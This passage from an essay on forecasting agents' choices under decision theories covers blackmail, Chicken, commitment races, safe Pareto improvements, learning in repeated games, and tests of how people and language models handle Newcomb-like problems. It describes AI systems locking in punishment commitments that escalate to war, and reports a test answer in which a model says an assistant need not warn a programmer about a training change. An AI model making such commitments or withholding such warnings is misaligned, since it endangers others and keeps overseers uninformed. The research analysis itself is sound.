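In other cases the blackmailer has to carry out the threat itself. If this would leave it 5 worse off, a CDT blackmailer that hasn't committed to the threat won't do it. A victim that knows this will refuse, so the forecaster has to find out whether the blackmailer is committed before predicting that a CDT victim will pay.

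### When an LDT victim refuses

LDT agents have a reputation for refusing to give in to threats. This is only true in some cases. An LDT victim compares policies without first taking into account that a demand has arrived. Let t₁ be its probability of receiving a demand if its policy is to pay, and t₂ its probability of receiving one if its policy is to refuse. Then:

Pay: −10 × t₁

Refuse: −100 × t₂

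The victim refuses only if t₂ is less than a tenth of t₁, which depends on how the blackmailer chooses its victims.

| Blackmailer | Value of paying | Value of refusing | LDT victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens those it expects to pay, right 99% of the time | −9.9 | −1 | Refuses |
| Threatens those it expects to pay, right 80% of the time | −8 | −20 | Pays |
| Threatens everyone | −10 | −100 | Pays |

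If the victim doesn't know whether it faces the 99% accurate blackmailer or the one that threatens everyone, it refuses when it thinks the second is less than about 9% likely.

The forecaster also has to ask what the other side would do if it couldn't influence the victim. Parfit calls a statement such as "I shall do X unless you do Y" a threat if X would be worse for both people, and a warning if X would be worse only for the person who hears it. When a homeowner stops paying the mortgage, the bank repossesses the house to recover its money. Refusing to pay wouldn't stop the bank from repossessing, so an LDT owner pays.

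### A demand for one dollar

Schwarz thinks refusing to pay a blackmailer can be insane. He imagines a victim who can escape ruin by paying $1 once. The victim is certain that nothing similar will happen again, so refusing wouldn't deter anybody. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible, so an FDT agent could still be blackmailed. According to Schwarz, FDT tells the victim to refuse because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. He finds this irrelevant because this victim already has been.

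A commenter called James replied that an FDT agent will pay if the demand is small enough and the blackmailer sometimes makes demands without regard to the victim's policy. The formulas above support him. Suppose the demand is $1, ruin is equivalent to losing $100,000, and the blackmailer is wrong about 1% of victims. A policy of refusing then costs $1,000 on average and a policy of paying costs 99 cents, so an LDT victim pays. Schwarz answered that his objection needs only some level of reliability at which FDT recommends refusing to pay $1. An error rate of one in a million is low enough. Refusing then costs 10 cents on average and paying costs almost $1, so the LDT victim refuses and, in the rare case where the demand arrives anyway, accepts ruin.

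Another defender of FDT argued that the victim shouldn't assume they are real, because they may exist only in the blackmailer's prediction, where refusing would prevent the demand. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

The defender's point is easier to accept if the blackmailer predicts by running a perfect simulation of the victim that can't tell it is a simulation. But this still doesn't determine what a CDT victim will do, even if the victim cares only about the real victim's payoff.

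- If the victim expects to pay, it will face the demand once in simulation and once in reality, so it may give each a probability of one half. Refusing would save the real victim 10 if this is the simulation and cost it 90 if this is reality. The victim therefore pays.
- If it expects to refuse, it infers that it must be the simulation, because the blackmailer never approaches a real victim that would refuse. Refusing then prevents the demand, so it refuses.

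Both expectations confirm themselves, and a forecaster would need to know which one the victim starts with.

Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average than selfish CDT agents, partly because they receive fewer demands. He prefers to compare how well agents do in each decision problem, however it came about, and the victim that pays does better by that test. As in Newcomb's problem, this dispute about rationality doesn't affect predictions of what each agent will do.

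### Who moved first

A blackmailer can try to get around an LDT victim's policy by committing to threaten everyone. The table implies that an LDT victim will pay such a blackmailer. But the victim has a reason to refuse if the blackmailer made this commitment only because it foresaw that LDT victims pay committed blackmailers, since a policy of refusing even them would have prevented the commitment. The blackmailer could then commit to threatening everyone regardless of how victims respond to commitments, and so on.

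The result depends on which side, if either, adapts to the other's commitment. If the victim adapts, the blackmailer gains 10 and the victim loses 10. If the blackmailer adapts, it makes no threat and both get 0. If neither adapts, the victim loses 100 and the blackmailer loses 5. As in Chicken, each side wants to commit first, and both lose if they commit to incompatible policies.

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that this danger is general. According to Kokotajlo, an agent that chooses entirely by the expected consequences of its actions, and doesn't care how its options came about, will threaten others if it expects them to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to credible threats itself, unless it is worried enough about its reputation. Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely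 control what the other does.

Which agent is "first" here depends on what each has learned about the other's commitments by the time it chooses, not on clock time. Suppose Ann chooses on Monday and Bob on Friday. On Sunday, Ann correctly predicts that Bob will dare, while Bob never thinks about what Ann will do. Ann swerves, although she chooses four days before Bob. Each agent gives way to the commitments it knows about, so an agent can lose the race by learning too much about its opponent.

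Both agents would do better if they learned more about each other before committing, but each has an incentive to commit early. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying, and when they meet many years later they end up in all-out war. One treats demands for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. That solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its limit, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

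These rules can disagree even about a simple division of money. Suppose two systems have $100 to divide and the first has no use for more than $50. The product of their gains is highest if each gets $50. But the most the first could gain is $50 and the most the second could gain is $100, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of its maximum, or $33.33 and $66.67. If the first insists on $50 and the second on $66.67, their demands add up to more than $100.

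One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system could bind itself to a devastating policy just by altering its code, could more easily convince others that it had done so, and might have less reason to fear retaliation. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), proposed that an agent could resist pressure from others by not simulating them until it had committed itself. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two agents' demands from escalating into disaster.

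### Two LDT agents in Chicken

Two identical LDT agents that know they are identical will both swerve, because each compares 0 for both swerving with −20 for both daring. For agents that are less sure of the connection, let q again be the probability that the other's choice depends on the same procedure, and let d be the probability that the other dares if it doesn't. Then:

Swerve: (1 − q) × (−5d)

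Dare: −20q + (1 − q) × (5 − 25d)

If d is 0.1, the agent dares when q is below about 0.13. Two LDT agents that both set q to 0.1 will therefore crash. If one sets q to 0.1 and the other to 0.2, the first dares and the second swerves.

DiGiovanni gives several reasons why agents with the same decision theory may not see their choices as closely connected. They may model the problem differently, attend to different evidence about each other, or approximate the ideal calculation in different ways. An agent that is confident its opponent will concede also has an incentive to decide by a different procedure, so that it can dare without the other daring too.

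Being updateless doesn't solve the problem either. A UDT agent can choose a policy that ignores whether the other driver has thrown away its steering wheel, which protects it from opponents that would commit only if they expected it to swerve. But DiGiovanni points out that if both agents ignore each other's commitments, they are again choosing simultaneously. Each will dare if it starts out confident enough that the other will swerve, and their initial beliefs need not match.

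### Refusing at random

An agent that never gives in does very badly against an opponent that has already committed to a demand. An agent can reduce the damage by sometimes giving in, as long as it does so too rarely to make the demand worthwhile for the opponent.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of $10. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps the rest. Otherwise, both get nothing. A CDT responder that cares only about money accepts any positive offer. A proposer that knows this and has to offer whole dollars will offer $1 and keep $9.

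Suppose instead that the responder thinks $5 each is fair. It accepts any offer of at least $5. If the proposer offers x dollars, with x below 5, the responder accepts with some probability p, and the proposer's expected payoff is p × (10 − x) dollars. To keep this below $5, the responder sets p below 5/(10 − x).

| Offer | Proposer would keep | Responder accepts with probability just below | Responder expects about |
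|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | 5/6 | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 5/7 | $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | 5/8 | $1.25 |
| $1 | $9 | 5/9 | $0.56 |

If the responder accepts an offer of $3 with probability 0.7, just below 5/7, the proposer expects 0.7 × $7 = $4.90 from that offer, less than the $5 it would get from a fair one. A proposer that knows the policy and wants only money will therefore offer $5. If a proposer offers $3 anyway, the responder expects $2.10, whereas it would get nothing if it always refused unfair offers. The forecaster can then say only that the responder has a 70% chance of accepting.

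As with the coin in Death in Damascus, the responder has to follow its random device, even when that means turning down $3. A CDT or EDT responder would have to bind itself to this beforehand, but an LDT responder wouldn't need to if it thinks the proposer predicted its policy and chose the offer accordingly.

The same method works in Chicken. If both drivers swerving is the fair outcome, an agent facing a driver committed to daring can swerve with a probability just below 0.8. This keeps the darer's expected payoff just below 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0. When deterrence fails, the agent's own expected payoff is about −8, which is better than the −20 it would get by always daring but about 3 worse than the −5 it would get by always swerving.

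### When the parties disagree about fairness

Suppose the proposer sincerely believes that it deserves $6, perhaps because it did more of the work, and offers $4. A responder that thinks $5 is fair will refuse slightly more than one time in six, which wastes about $1.67 of the $10 on average. If the proposer thinks it deserves $8 and offers $2, the average waste is about $3.75. Small disagreements therefore waste much less money under this policy than they would if the responder always refused unfair offers.

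But the proposer can use the same method. It can commit to offering $4 and, if the responder insists on $5, to agreeing only 79% of the time, with no deal otherwise. Insisting is then worth 0.79 × $5 = $3.95 to the responder, so a responder that treats the proposer's policy as fixed accepts $4. A proposer that treats the responder's policy as fixed offers $5, so the outcome still depends on who moved first, even with randomised policies.

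Under what DiGiovanni calls the "Fair Policy", an agent commits to a fair demand and rejects unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. He argues that this solves the bargaining problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt the policy or the other side will choose its best reply to it. An agent that adopts the policy itself refuses to adapt to the other side's demands, so it shouldn't be extremely confident that the other side will adapt to it.

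He also discusses Yudkowsky's suggestion that each side start from the deal it considers fair and, if the other rejects it, propose a series of further deals, each worse for the proposer and slightly worse for the other side. If their ideas of fairness aren't too far apart, they will reach a deal that wastes something but is better than a fight, and neither can gain by starting from a greedier idea of what is fair. But an agent that is confident its opponent would otherwise back down may refuse to take part, for fear that the procedure will make disagreement less dangerous and so encourage the opponent to demand more.

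### Safe Pareto improvements

The parties to a conflict may be able to make it less destructive even if nobody can predict who will win. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) study players who delegate their decisions to representatives. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that is certain to leave every player at least as well off as under the original instructions.

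In their main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each country's representative can demand the desert or refrain, with or without raising an army. A country without an army does very badly if the other has one, so by default both representatives raise armies. If both then demand the desert, the countries go to war and each loses 5 units of utility.

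The countries can instead instruct their representatives not to raise armies, and to act as if both demanding the desert were as bad as war. For the representatives, the new game has the same payoffs as the old choice between demanding and refraining with an army, so they should play it the same way. The countries' own payoffs, with Aliceland's first, are as follows.

| What the representatives do | With armies | Without armies |
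|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland's demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia's demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If the original instructions would have led to war with probability w, each country gains 6w on average, and neither can lose. The countries don't need to know w or agree on who should get the desert.

The guarantee depends on two assumptions about the representatives. The first is that they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't change how they play. The second is that they play games with the same structure in the same way. A representative that followed its country's true payoffs in the new game would break the second assumption. It would always demand the desert, because demanding would yield more than refraining whether the other side demands (1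 rather than 0) or refrains (2 rather than 1).

Each country must also make its new instructions conditional on the other's, because otherwise one could raise an army while the other had none. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest an instruction to play the new game if the other country has given an analogous instruction, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. They prove that players can reach any safe Pareto improvement through a program equilibrium of this kind if the original instructions would give each player at least what it could secure against opponents trying to minimise its payoff.

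Researchers have since looked for improvements that need less cooperation or transparency. In the journal version of *Safe Pareto Improvements*, Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in which only one player has to change its representative's options and goals. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study promises that others can check by watching the game, such as a promise not to use certain actions. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) consider someone who must choose a game for a group of agents without knowing which equilibrium they would reach.

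The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes two further methods in its 2026 research agenda. In one, the agents bargain as they otherwise would, but if bargaining fails, they simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting a real one. In the other, an agent gives its successor a surrogate goal, a new goal that the successor cares about slightly more than the agent's original one. Anyone who wants to threaten the successor will then threaten the new goal, and carrying out the threat won't harm the original goal.

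A forecaster still can't assume that agents will adopt an improvement just because it would benefit them all. An agent may fear that its opponent will demand more once conflict is less harmful. An agent that wants its opponent to take part may therefore have to prove that its own demands are the same as they would have been if the opponent had refused, which requires some way to verify what it would have done. The agents may also insist on different improvements. Aliceland and Bobbesia would both rather see either country get the desert than fight a war, but they could quarrel over which of these outcomes should replace the war.

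The forecast also depends on when the agents can verify each other's commitments. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, and neither can verify the other's commitment until after making its own. If those commitments rule out a safe Pareto improvement, the forecaster should expect a conflict, even if both systems would have accepted one earlier.

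## Using past choices to improve the prediction

A forecaster can use an agent's past choices to infer some of what its decision theory doesn't specify. Suppose an EDT agent plays Newcomb's problem several times, and the forecaster doesn't know how accurate the agent thinks the predictor is. If the transparent box holds x dollars, the agent takes one box when its probability p that the prediction is correct is above 0.5 + x/2,000,000. The forecaster sees it take one box when x is 400,000 and both boxes when x is 600,000. So p is between 0.7 and 0.8, and the forecaster can predict the agent's choice for any x below 400,000 or above 600,000.

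This works only if the agent's opinion of the predictor stays the same from one choice to the next. In a game, the players learn about each other and may change their behaviour as a result. Young (2007) writes in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning* that in games "the act of learning changes the thing to be learned".

### Learning to predict in a repeated game

In a repeated game, the same players play a game many times and see what everyone did each time. A strategy for the repeated game specifies what to do after every possible history of play. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that rational players can learn to predict one another in such a game.

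Their players start with prior probabilities for the strategies the others might use. They update these by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, and maximise their own expected payoffs, with later rounds counting for less. The main condition is that each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using. The players' forecasts then become accurate with probability 1, and their play comes to resemble an exact or approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

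A simple case shows why a tiny probability is enough. Suppose Bob plays Heads in every round, and Ann's prior gives this strategy a probability of 0.001. She must give any unbroken run of Heads, however long, a probability of at least 0.001. The probability she gives the run is the product of her forecasts for the separate rounds. If she gave Heads a probability below 1/2 in ten rounds, the product would be below (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.00098, which is too low. So she can make that mistake in at most nine rounds, even if the game never ends.

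*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which rational players satisfy the condition. All but one of the possible strategies cooperate until a certain round, or until the opponent defects if that happens sooner, and then defect for ever. The remaining strategy never defects first. A player who expects an opponent of this kind does best to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect. This is one of the possible strategies, so each player's prior contains a grain of truth about the other. Two such players will either cooperate for ever or both defect from some round onwards. The outcome depends on their priors, because Kalai and Lehrer's theorem doesn't select an equilibrium.

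The players also learn only about situations that arise. If they always cooperate, neither finds out what the other would have done after a defection, and neither does a forecaster who has only watched them.

### Why a grain of truth is hard to guarantee

Leike and colleagues note that their example fails if we add one more strategy, TitForTat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The best reply to a prior that includes TitForTat is not in the enlarged set, so a player whose prior covers only that set assigns zero probability to what a rational opponent will do. We could add the missing best replies, but the best replies to a prior that includes those might be missing too.

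The economist John Nachbar argued in 1997 that this difficulty is widespread. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, illustrate his point with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show Heads or Tails. Ann wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. Suppose that each cares only about the current round and believes that the other plays Heads with some fixed but unknown probability, with every value equally likely at first. If Bob has played Heads in six of the first ten rounds, Ann's forecast for Heads is 7/12, so she plays Heads with certainty. Both players are mistaken about each other, because each assumes that the other's probability of playing Heads is fixed, when it actually depends on the moves made so far.

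Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, state Nachbar's theorem as a conflict between four conditions on a set of strategies. In repeated games like matching pennies, no set can satisfy all of them:

- Each player learns to predict any opponent whose strategy is in the set.
- Making a simple change to a strategy in the set, such as swapping the names of the actions, gives another strategy in the set.
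- For every strategy that randomises, the set contains a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the first gives more than some minimum probability.
- Each player always has a best reply, or nearly a best reply, in the set.

Suppose, for example, that Ann uses a deterministic best reply. A simple change turns it into a strategy for Bob that works out her next move and plays the opposite, so she loses every round. If Bob's strategy is in the set, Ann learns to predict it. But then, if she is rational, she would match his moves and win, which contradicts her losing every round. The argument resembles the one about the program that runs PREDICT on itself and does the opposite.

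### Foster and Young's theorem

Nachbar's result assumes restrictions on what players believe. Foster and Young prove that in some games rational players can't learn to predict each other, whatever their initial beliefs and however they learn from each other's moves.

They slightly change the payoffs of matching pennies. Ann's become:

| | Bob plays Heads | Bob plays Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays Heads | 1 + a | −1 + b |
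| Ann plays Tails | −1 + c | 1 + d |

Bob's payoffs have the opposite signs and four small additions of their own. Before the first round, all eight additions are drawn at random from a continuous distribution on a short interval around 0. Both players know the distribution, but each knows only their own payoffs. Foster and Young compare this to playing for ice cream and bags of chips when neither player knows how much the other likes each prize. Ann and Bob then play forever with the same payoffs, and each always chooses the action that maximises their expected payoff given their forecasts.

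To say what counts as learning to predict, let pₜ be the probability that Ann's forecast gives to Heads in round t, and let qₜ be the probability with which Bob's strategy actually plays Heads. Ann learns to predict Bob if the mean square of her errors goes to zero:

(1/T) × Σ (pₜ − qₜ)² → 0 as T grows

The sum runs over rounds 1 to T, and the condition has to hold for almost every course the game could take. Ann only has to know roughly how likely Bob is to play Heads, not how his coin will land if he tosses one. She may make bad mistakes, as long as they become rare. If she were completely wrong in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on, but right in all the others, she would still meet the standard. If she were always wrong by 0.3, the average would stay at 0.09 and she would fail.

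By the theorem, if the interval is short enough, then for almost all payoffs, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other. Their play also fails to come close to a Nash equilibrium.

The reasoning is easiest to follow for players who care only about the current round, a case that James Jordan had treated in 1993.

1. Suppose that both players forecast well and Ann is going to play Heads for certain. Bob foresees that she very probably will, so he plays Tails for certain. Ann foresees this too, so she should play Tails. Every other pair of certain moves breaks down in the same way. At least one player must therefore be randomising.
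2. A player who strictly maximises expected payoff randomises only if both moves are worth exactly the same. If Ann expects Heads with probability p, she is indifferent only when p(1 + a) + (1 − p)(−1 + b) = p(−1 + c) + (1 − p)(1 + d).
3. Given p, b, c and d, at most one value of a satisfies this equation. If p is 1/2, for example, a has to equal c + d − b. The probability that a draw from a continuous distribution gives exactly that number is zero.
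4. Ann may make many different forecasts during the game, and any of them could be the one that makes her indifferent. But each forecast depends only on her initial beliefs and the moves so far. After ten rounds there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible histories, so she has at most that many possible forecasts for the eleventh round. The probability of indifference is zero for each, and adding up these zeros over every history and every round still gives zero.

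So neither player ever randomises, and in every round at least one of them makes a bad forecast. Step 4 requires that Ann's forecasts don't depend on her own payoffs. This is reasonable because Bob doesn't know her payoffs and can't react to them, so they don't help her predict what he will do.

The argument is harder to make for players who care about the future, because they can use long conditional plans that involve no randomising, and indifference no longer comes down to a simple equation. Foster and Young first show that if both players forecast well for long enough, neither can expect to gain much, because one player's winnings are nearly the other's losses and each could get about zero by tossing a fair coin. If either player became nearly certain to make some move, the other would foresee it and profit, so both must randomise for many rounds in a row. Ann must then be indifferent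 between playing Heads in every one of those rounds and playing Tails in every one. If there are enough rounds, adding the same amount to both of her payoffs for Heads always makes Heads look better, so once again at most one amount can make her indifferent.

### What an onlooker can still predict

The theorem is about the players' forecasts of each other, but Foster and Young note that someone watching them may still find regular averages. In a learning rule called fictitious play, each player assumes that the other will play Heads as often as in the past and chooses the best reply. In games like matching pennies, the long-run frequencies approach those of the mixed equilibrium, which are one half each in the original game. An onlooker can therefore predict that Ann will play Heads about half the time, although she is certain of her move in nearly every round.

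Players who care only about the current round never randomise in the altered game, so anyone who knew their payoffs, initial beliefs and learning rules could calculate every move. Bob can't because he doesn't know Ann's payoffs.

Bob can learn something about Ann's payoffs from her moves, but not enough to predict her reliably. Foster and Young consider players whose forecasts correctly reflect everything that past play reveals about payoffs. Suppose that, of the possible Anns who would have made the same moves so far, half would now play Heads and half would play Tails. Bob's best forecast is then 50%, which is accurate for the group but badly wrong for the Ann he is playing, since she is one kind or the other.

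The theorem also doesn't imply that every game is unpredictable. If defection gives each player a higher payoff in every round whatever the other does, and neither cares about the future, they can easily learn to expect defection. For any finite game whose payoffs contain normally distributed errors, Foster and Young prove only that learning fails with some positive probability. The proof also requires players to act on even the smallest difference in expected payoff, so it doesn't cover a player who tosses a coin when two options differ by a millionth of a cent.

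### Players who share an oracle

Ann and Bob could learn to predict each other if they had beliefs that made them exactly indifferent at the right moments. In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced a way to construct such beliefs. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that can be asked whether a program outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, even if the program itself consults the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. It also has some freedom in how it answers when a program might never finish.

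A program could ask the oracle whether the program is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then output the opposite of the oracle's answer. Any definite answer would be wrong, as with PREDICT, but the oracle can answer 1 half the time and 0 half the time. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to give either answer.

Leike and colleagues use such an oracle to solve the grain of truth problem. A player's prior can give positive probability to every strategy that a program can compute with the oracle's help, including all ordinary computable strategies. The player finds its best reply by asking the oracle which action is worth more. If two actions are worth the same, the oracle picks one, possibly at random. A program can carry out this procedure with the oracle, so the other players' priors already include it.

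They inferred that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem would apply to these players. Wyeth and colleagues say that this earlier work didn't prove it or construct the class of strategies it requires, and they do both. They show that if the players know the game and a program can compute its payoffs, rational players whose priors cover the whole class will eventually play almost as if they were in an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care very little about the future will eventually choose Heads about half the time, and each will expect this of the other.

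This doesn't contradict the impossibility results. The class violates the third of Nachbar's conditions because it contains a randomising strategy that no deterministic strategy in the class can imitate. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply here because it needs payoffs that could be any real number in an interval, whereas the payoffs here must be computable, and far fewer numbers are. The oracle's answers also help to determine the players' exact beliefs, so those answers can make two actions worth exactly the same.

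If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth isn't always enough. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one player in matching pennies repeats Heads, Heads, Tails forever, and the other always plays Heads. The second player wins only a third of the time and could win every round by playing the opposite of the pattern. But its prior assigns a very high probability to getting nothing ever again if it departs from its current policy, so it never experiments. The first player doesn't experiment for the same reason.

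Players can avoid this by using Thompson sampling. Each player picks a hypothesis about its environment at random, weighted by its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that if every player does this, the probability that each is playing nearly a best response approaches 1.

These results depend on much more than rationality. No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly. For some oracles, a program can produce a series of guesses that approach the right answers, but it can't determine when its guesses are close enough. All the players must also use the same oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what would justify this assumption. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. The results show that rational players could in principle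 learn to predict each other, but for two unrelated agents with private payoffs, Foster and Young's pessimistic result seems a better guide.

### Whether people follow one theory

All these players apply the same decision rule in every round. To predict an agent's choice in one kind of problem from its choice in another, a forecaster needs to know whether the agent follows the same theory in both.

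The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tested people on both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem in *Thinking through Uncertainty* (1992). Students played a series of games on a computer for points. In the Prisoner's Dilemmas, each player got 75 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 85 and the other got 25. Sometimes the students learned the other player's move before choosing.

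| What the student knew | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| The other player had defected | 3% |
| The other player had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the other player's move | 37% |

A CDT agent that cares only about its own points defects in all three cases. An EDT agent with the same goal defects if it knows the other player's move. If it doesn't know, and gives probability r to the other player making the same choice, it expects 25 + 50r points from cooperating and 85 − 55r from defecting, so it cooperates if r is above about 0.57. Some of the students therefore chose as EDT agents would. But 16% cooperated with someone they knew had already cooperated, and neither theory recommends that unless they cared about more than their own points.

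At the end of the session, the students faced a version of Newcomb's problem. They could take a box that held either 250 points or nothing, or take that box and another 20 points. They read that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier play, and that 92% of people who took one box had found the 250 points, compared with 17% of those who took both. An EDT agent that believed this would expect 0.92 × 250 = 230 points from taking one box and 0.17 × 250 + 20 = 62.5 points from taking both. Of the students, 65% took one box and the rest took both.

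All of the students would have taken one box if they had followed EDT and believed the instructions, and none would have if they had followed CDT and thought the contents already settled. The group may have contained followers of both theories, or the students may not have followed any theory consistently. More of them took one box than cooperated, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because an EDT agent that doubts the other player will choose as it does can take one box and still defect. Shafir and Tversky thought that many people fail to consider each possibility separately when they are uncertain, and that some act as if their choice could influence a result that is already fixed.

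### Whether language models follow one theory

Researchers can ask a language model many more questions than a student would be willing to answer, and can ask the same question repeatedly. In 2024, Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues created a dataset for testing how models reason about problems like Newcomb's. Its capability questions, such as what EDT recommends in a given case, have answers that decision theorists of every school accept. Its attitude questions require a judgement on which the schools disagree. A model could answer every capability question about EDT correctly and still choose as CDT recommends.

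Attitudes varied a great deal among the models of that time, and more capable models tended to favour EDT. Each model's attitudes were also fairly consistent across different types of question. Developers have since replaced those models, but *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the same connection between capability and support for EDT when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026.

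However, Opus 4.7 doesn't always follow EDT. In a discussion of the post *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Emery Cooper, who helped to create the dataset, lists 17 attitude questions on which the model didn't fully agree with the EDT answer. In Cooper's view, EDT, its updateless version and FDT all give the same answer to 13 of these, so we can't explain those disagreements by saying that the model follows FDT instead. One of the 13 resembles a version of the smoking problem in which both EDT and FDT recommend smoking, because the agent already knows about its own desire to smoke. Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking, so a forecaster who treated it as an EDT or FDT agent would have got this wrong.

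Cooper left out another 16 questions where the model's answers partly conflicted with EDT, because they test something other than the model's own choices. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program will train an agent to behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does. Asked whether the assistant must warn the programmer, Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. This counts as the "CDT" answer, but someone who follows EDT could also think a warning was unnecessary.

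Kundu and colleagues told each of nine models how similar it was to the other player in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, and recorded ten choices at each level. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

| Model | Choices as the stated similarity rose |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Changed sharply from defecting to cooperating |
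| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Changed over several levels from defecting to cooperating |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Changed from defecting to cooperating |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defected |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, and never above that |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both moves throughout, cooperating slightly more as similarity rose |

The six models in the first three rows always defected at 0% similarity, always cooperated at 100%, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. This is roughly what an EDT agent would do. GPT 5.4 mini chose as a CDT agent would, and in its written reasoning it often treated the other player as a separate decision-maker that it couldn't influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 doesn't fit either theory in any simple way, because greater similarity should never make an EDT agent less willing to cooperate, all else equal. Its 70% cooperation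 rate is a rough estimate, since it made only ten choices at each level, but the drop to zero is harder to explain by chance.

Even when a model seems to follow EDT, the forecaster has to know how it interprets the similarity score. Many of the models took 60% similarity to mean a 60% chance that the other player would make the same move. Usually they assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. With the payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1 used earlier, cooperating is then worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and defecting is worth 1, so the model should cooperate. In a few cases they assumed that the other player would otherwise make the opposite move. Cooperating is still worth 1.2, but defecting is now worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8, so the model should defect.

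Some of the models' choices are hard to explain by any such calculation. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but wasn't available. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores based on random noise, though an EDT agent that understood how the scores were produced would see no reason in them to cooperate. Some models also cooperated much less when the instructions described the same information as a measure of difference instead of similarity.

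Kundu and colleagues also used another language model to classify the players' stated reasons. As the stated similarity rose, up to 96% of the explanations used reasoning like Hofstadter's superrationality. All the models also cited their own payoff as an important reason and seldom mentioned the players' total payoff, which suggests that they cooperated to get the best outcome for themselves. But a model that can explain superrationality won't necessarily act on it when the wording or the number of players changes. For example, cooperation fell when there were more than two players. A forecaster should therefore give most weight to a model's past choices in similar, and similarly worded, problems, and less to its answers about which theory is right.
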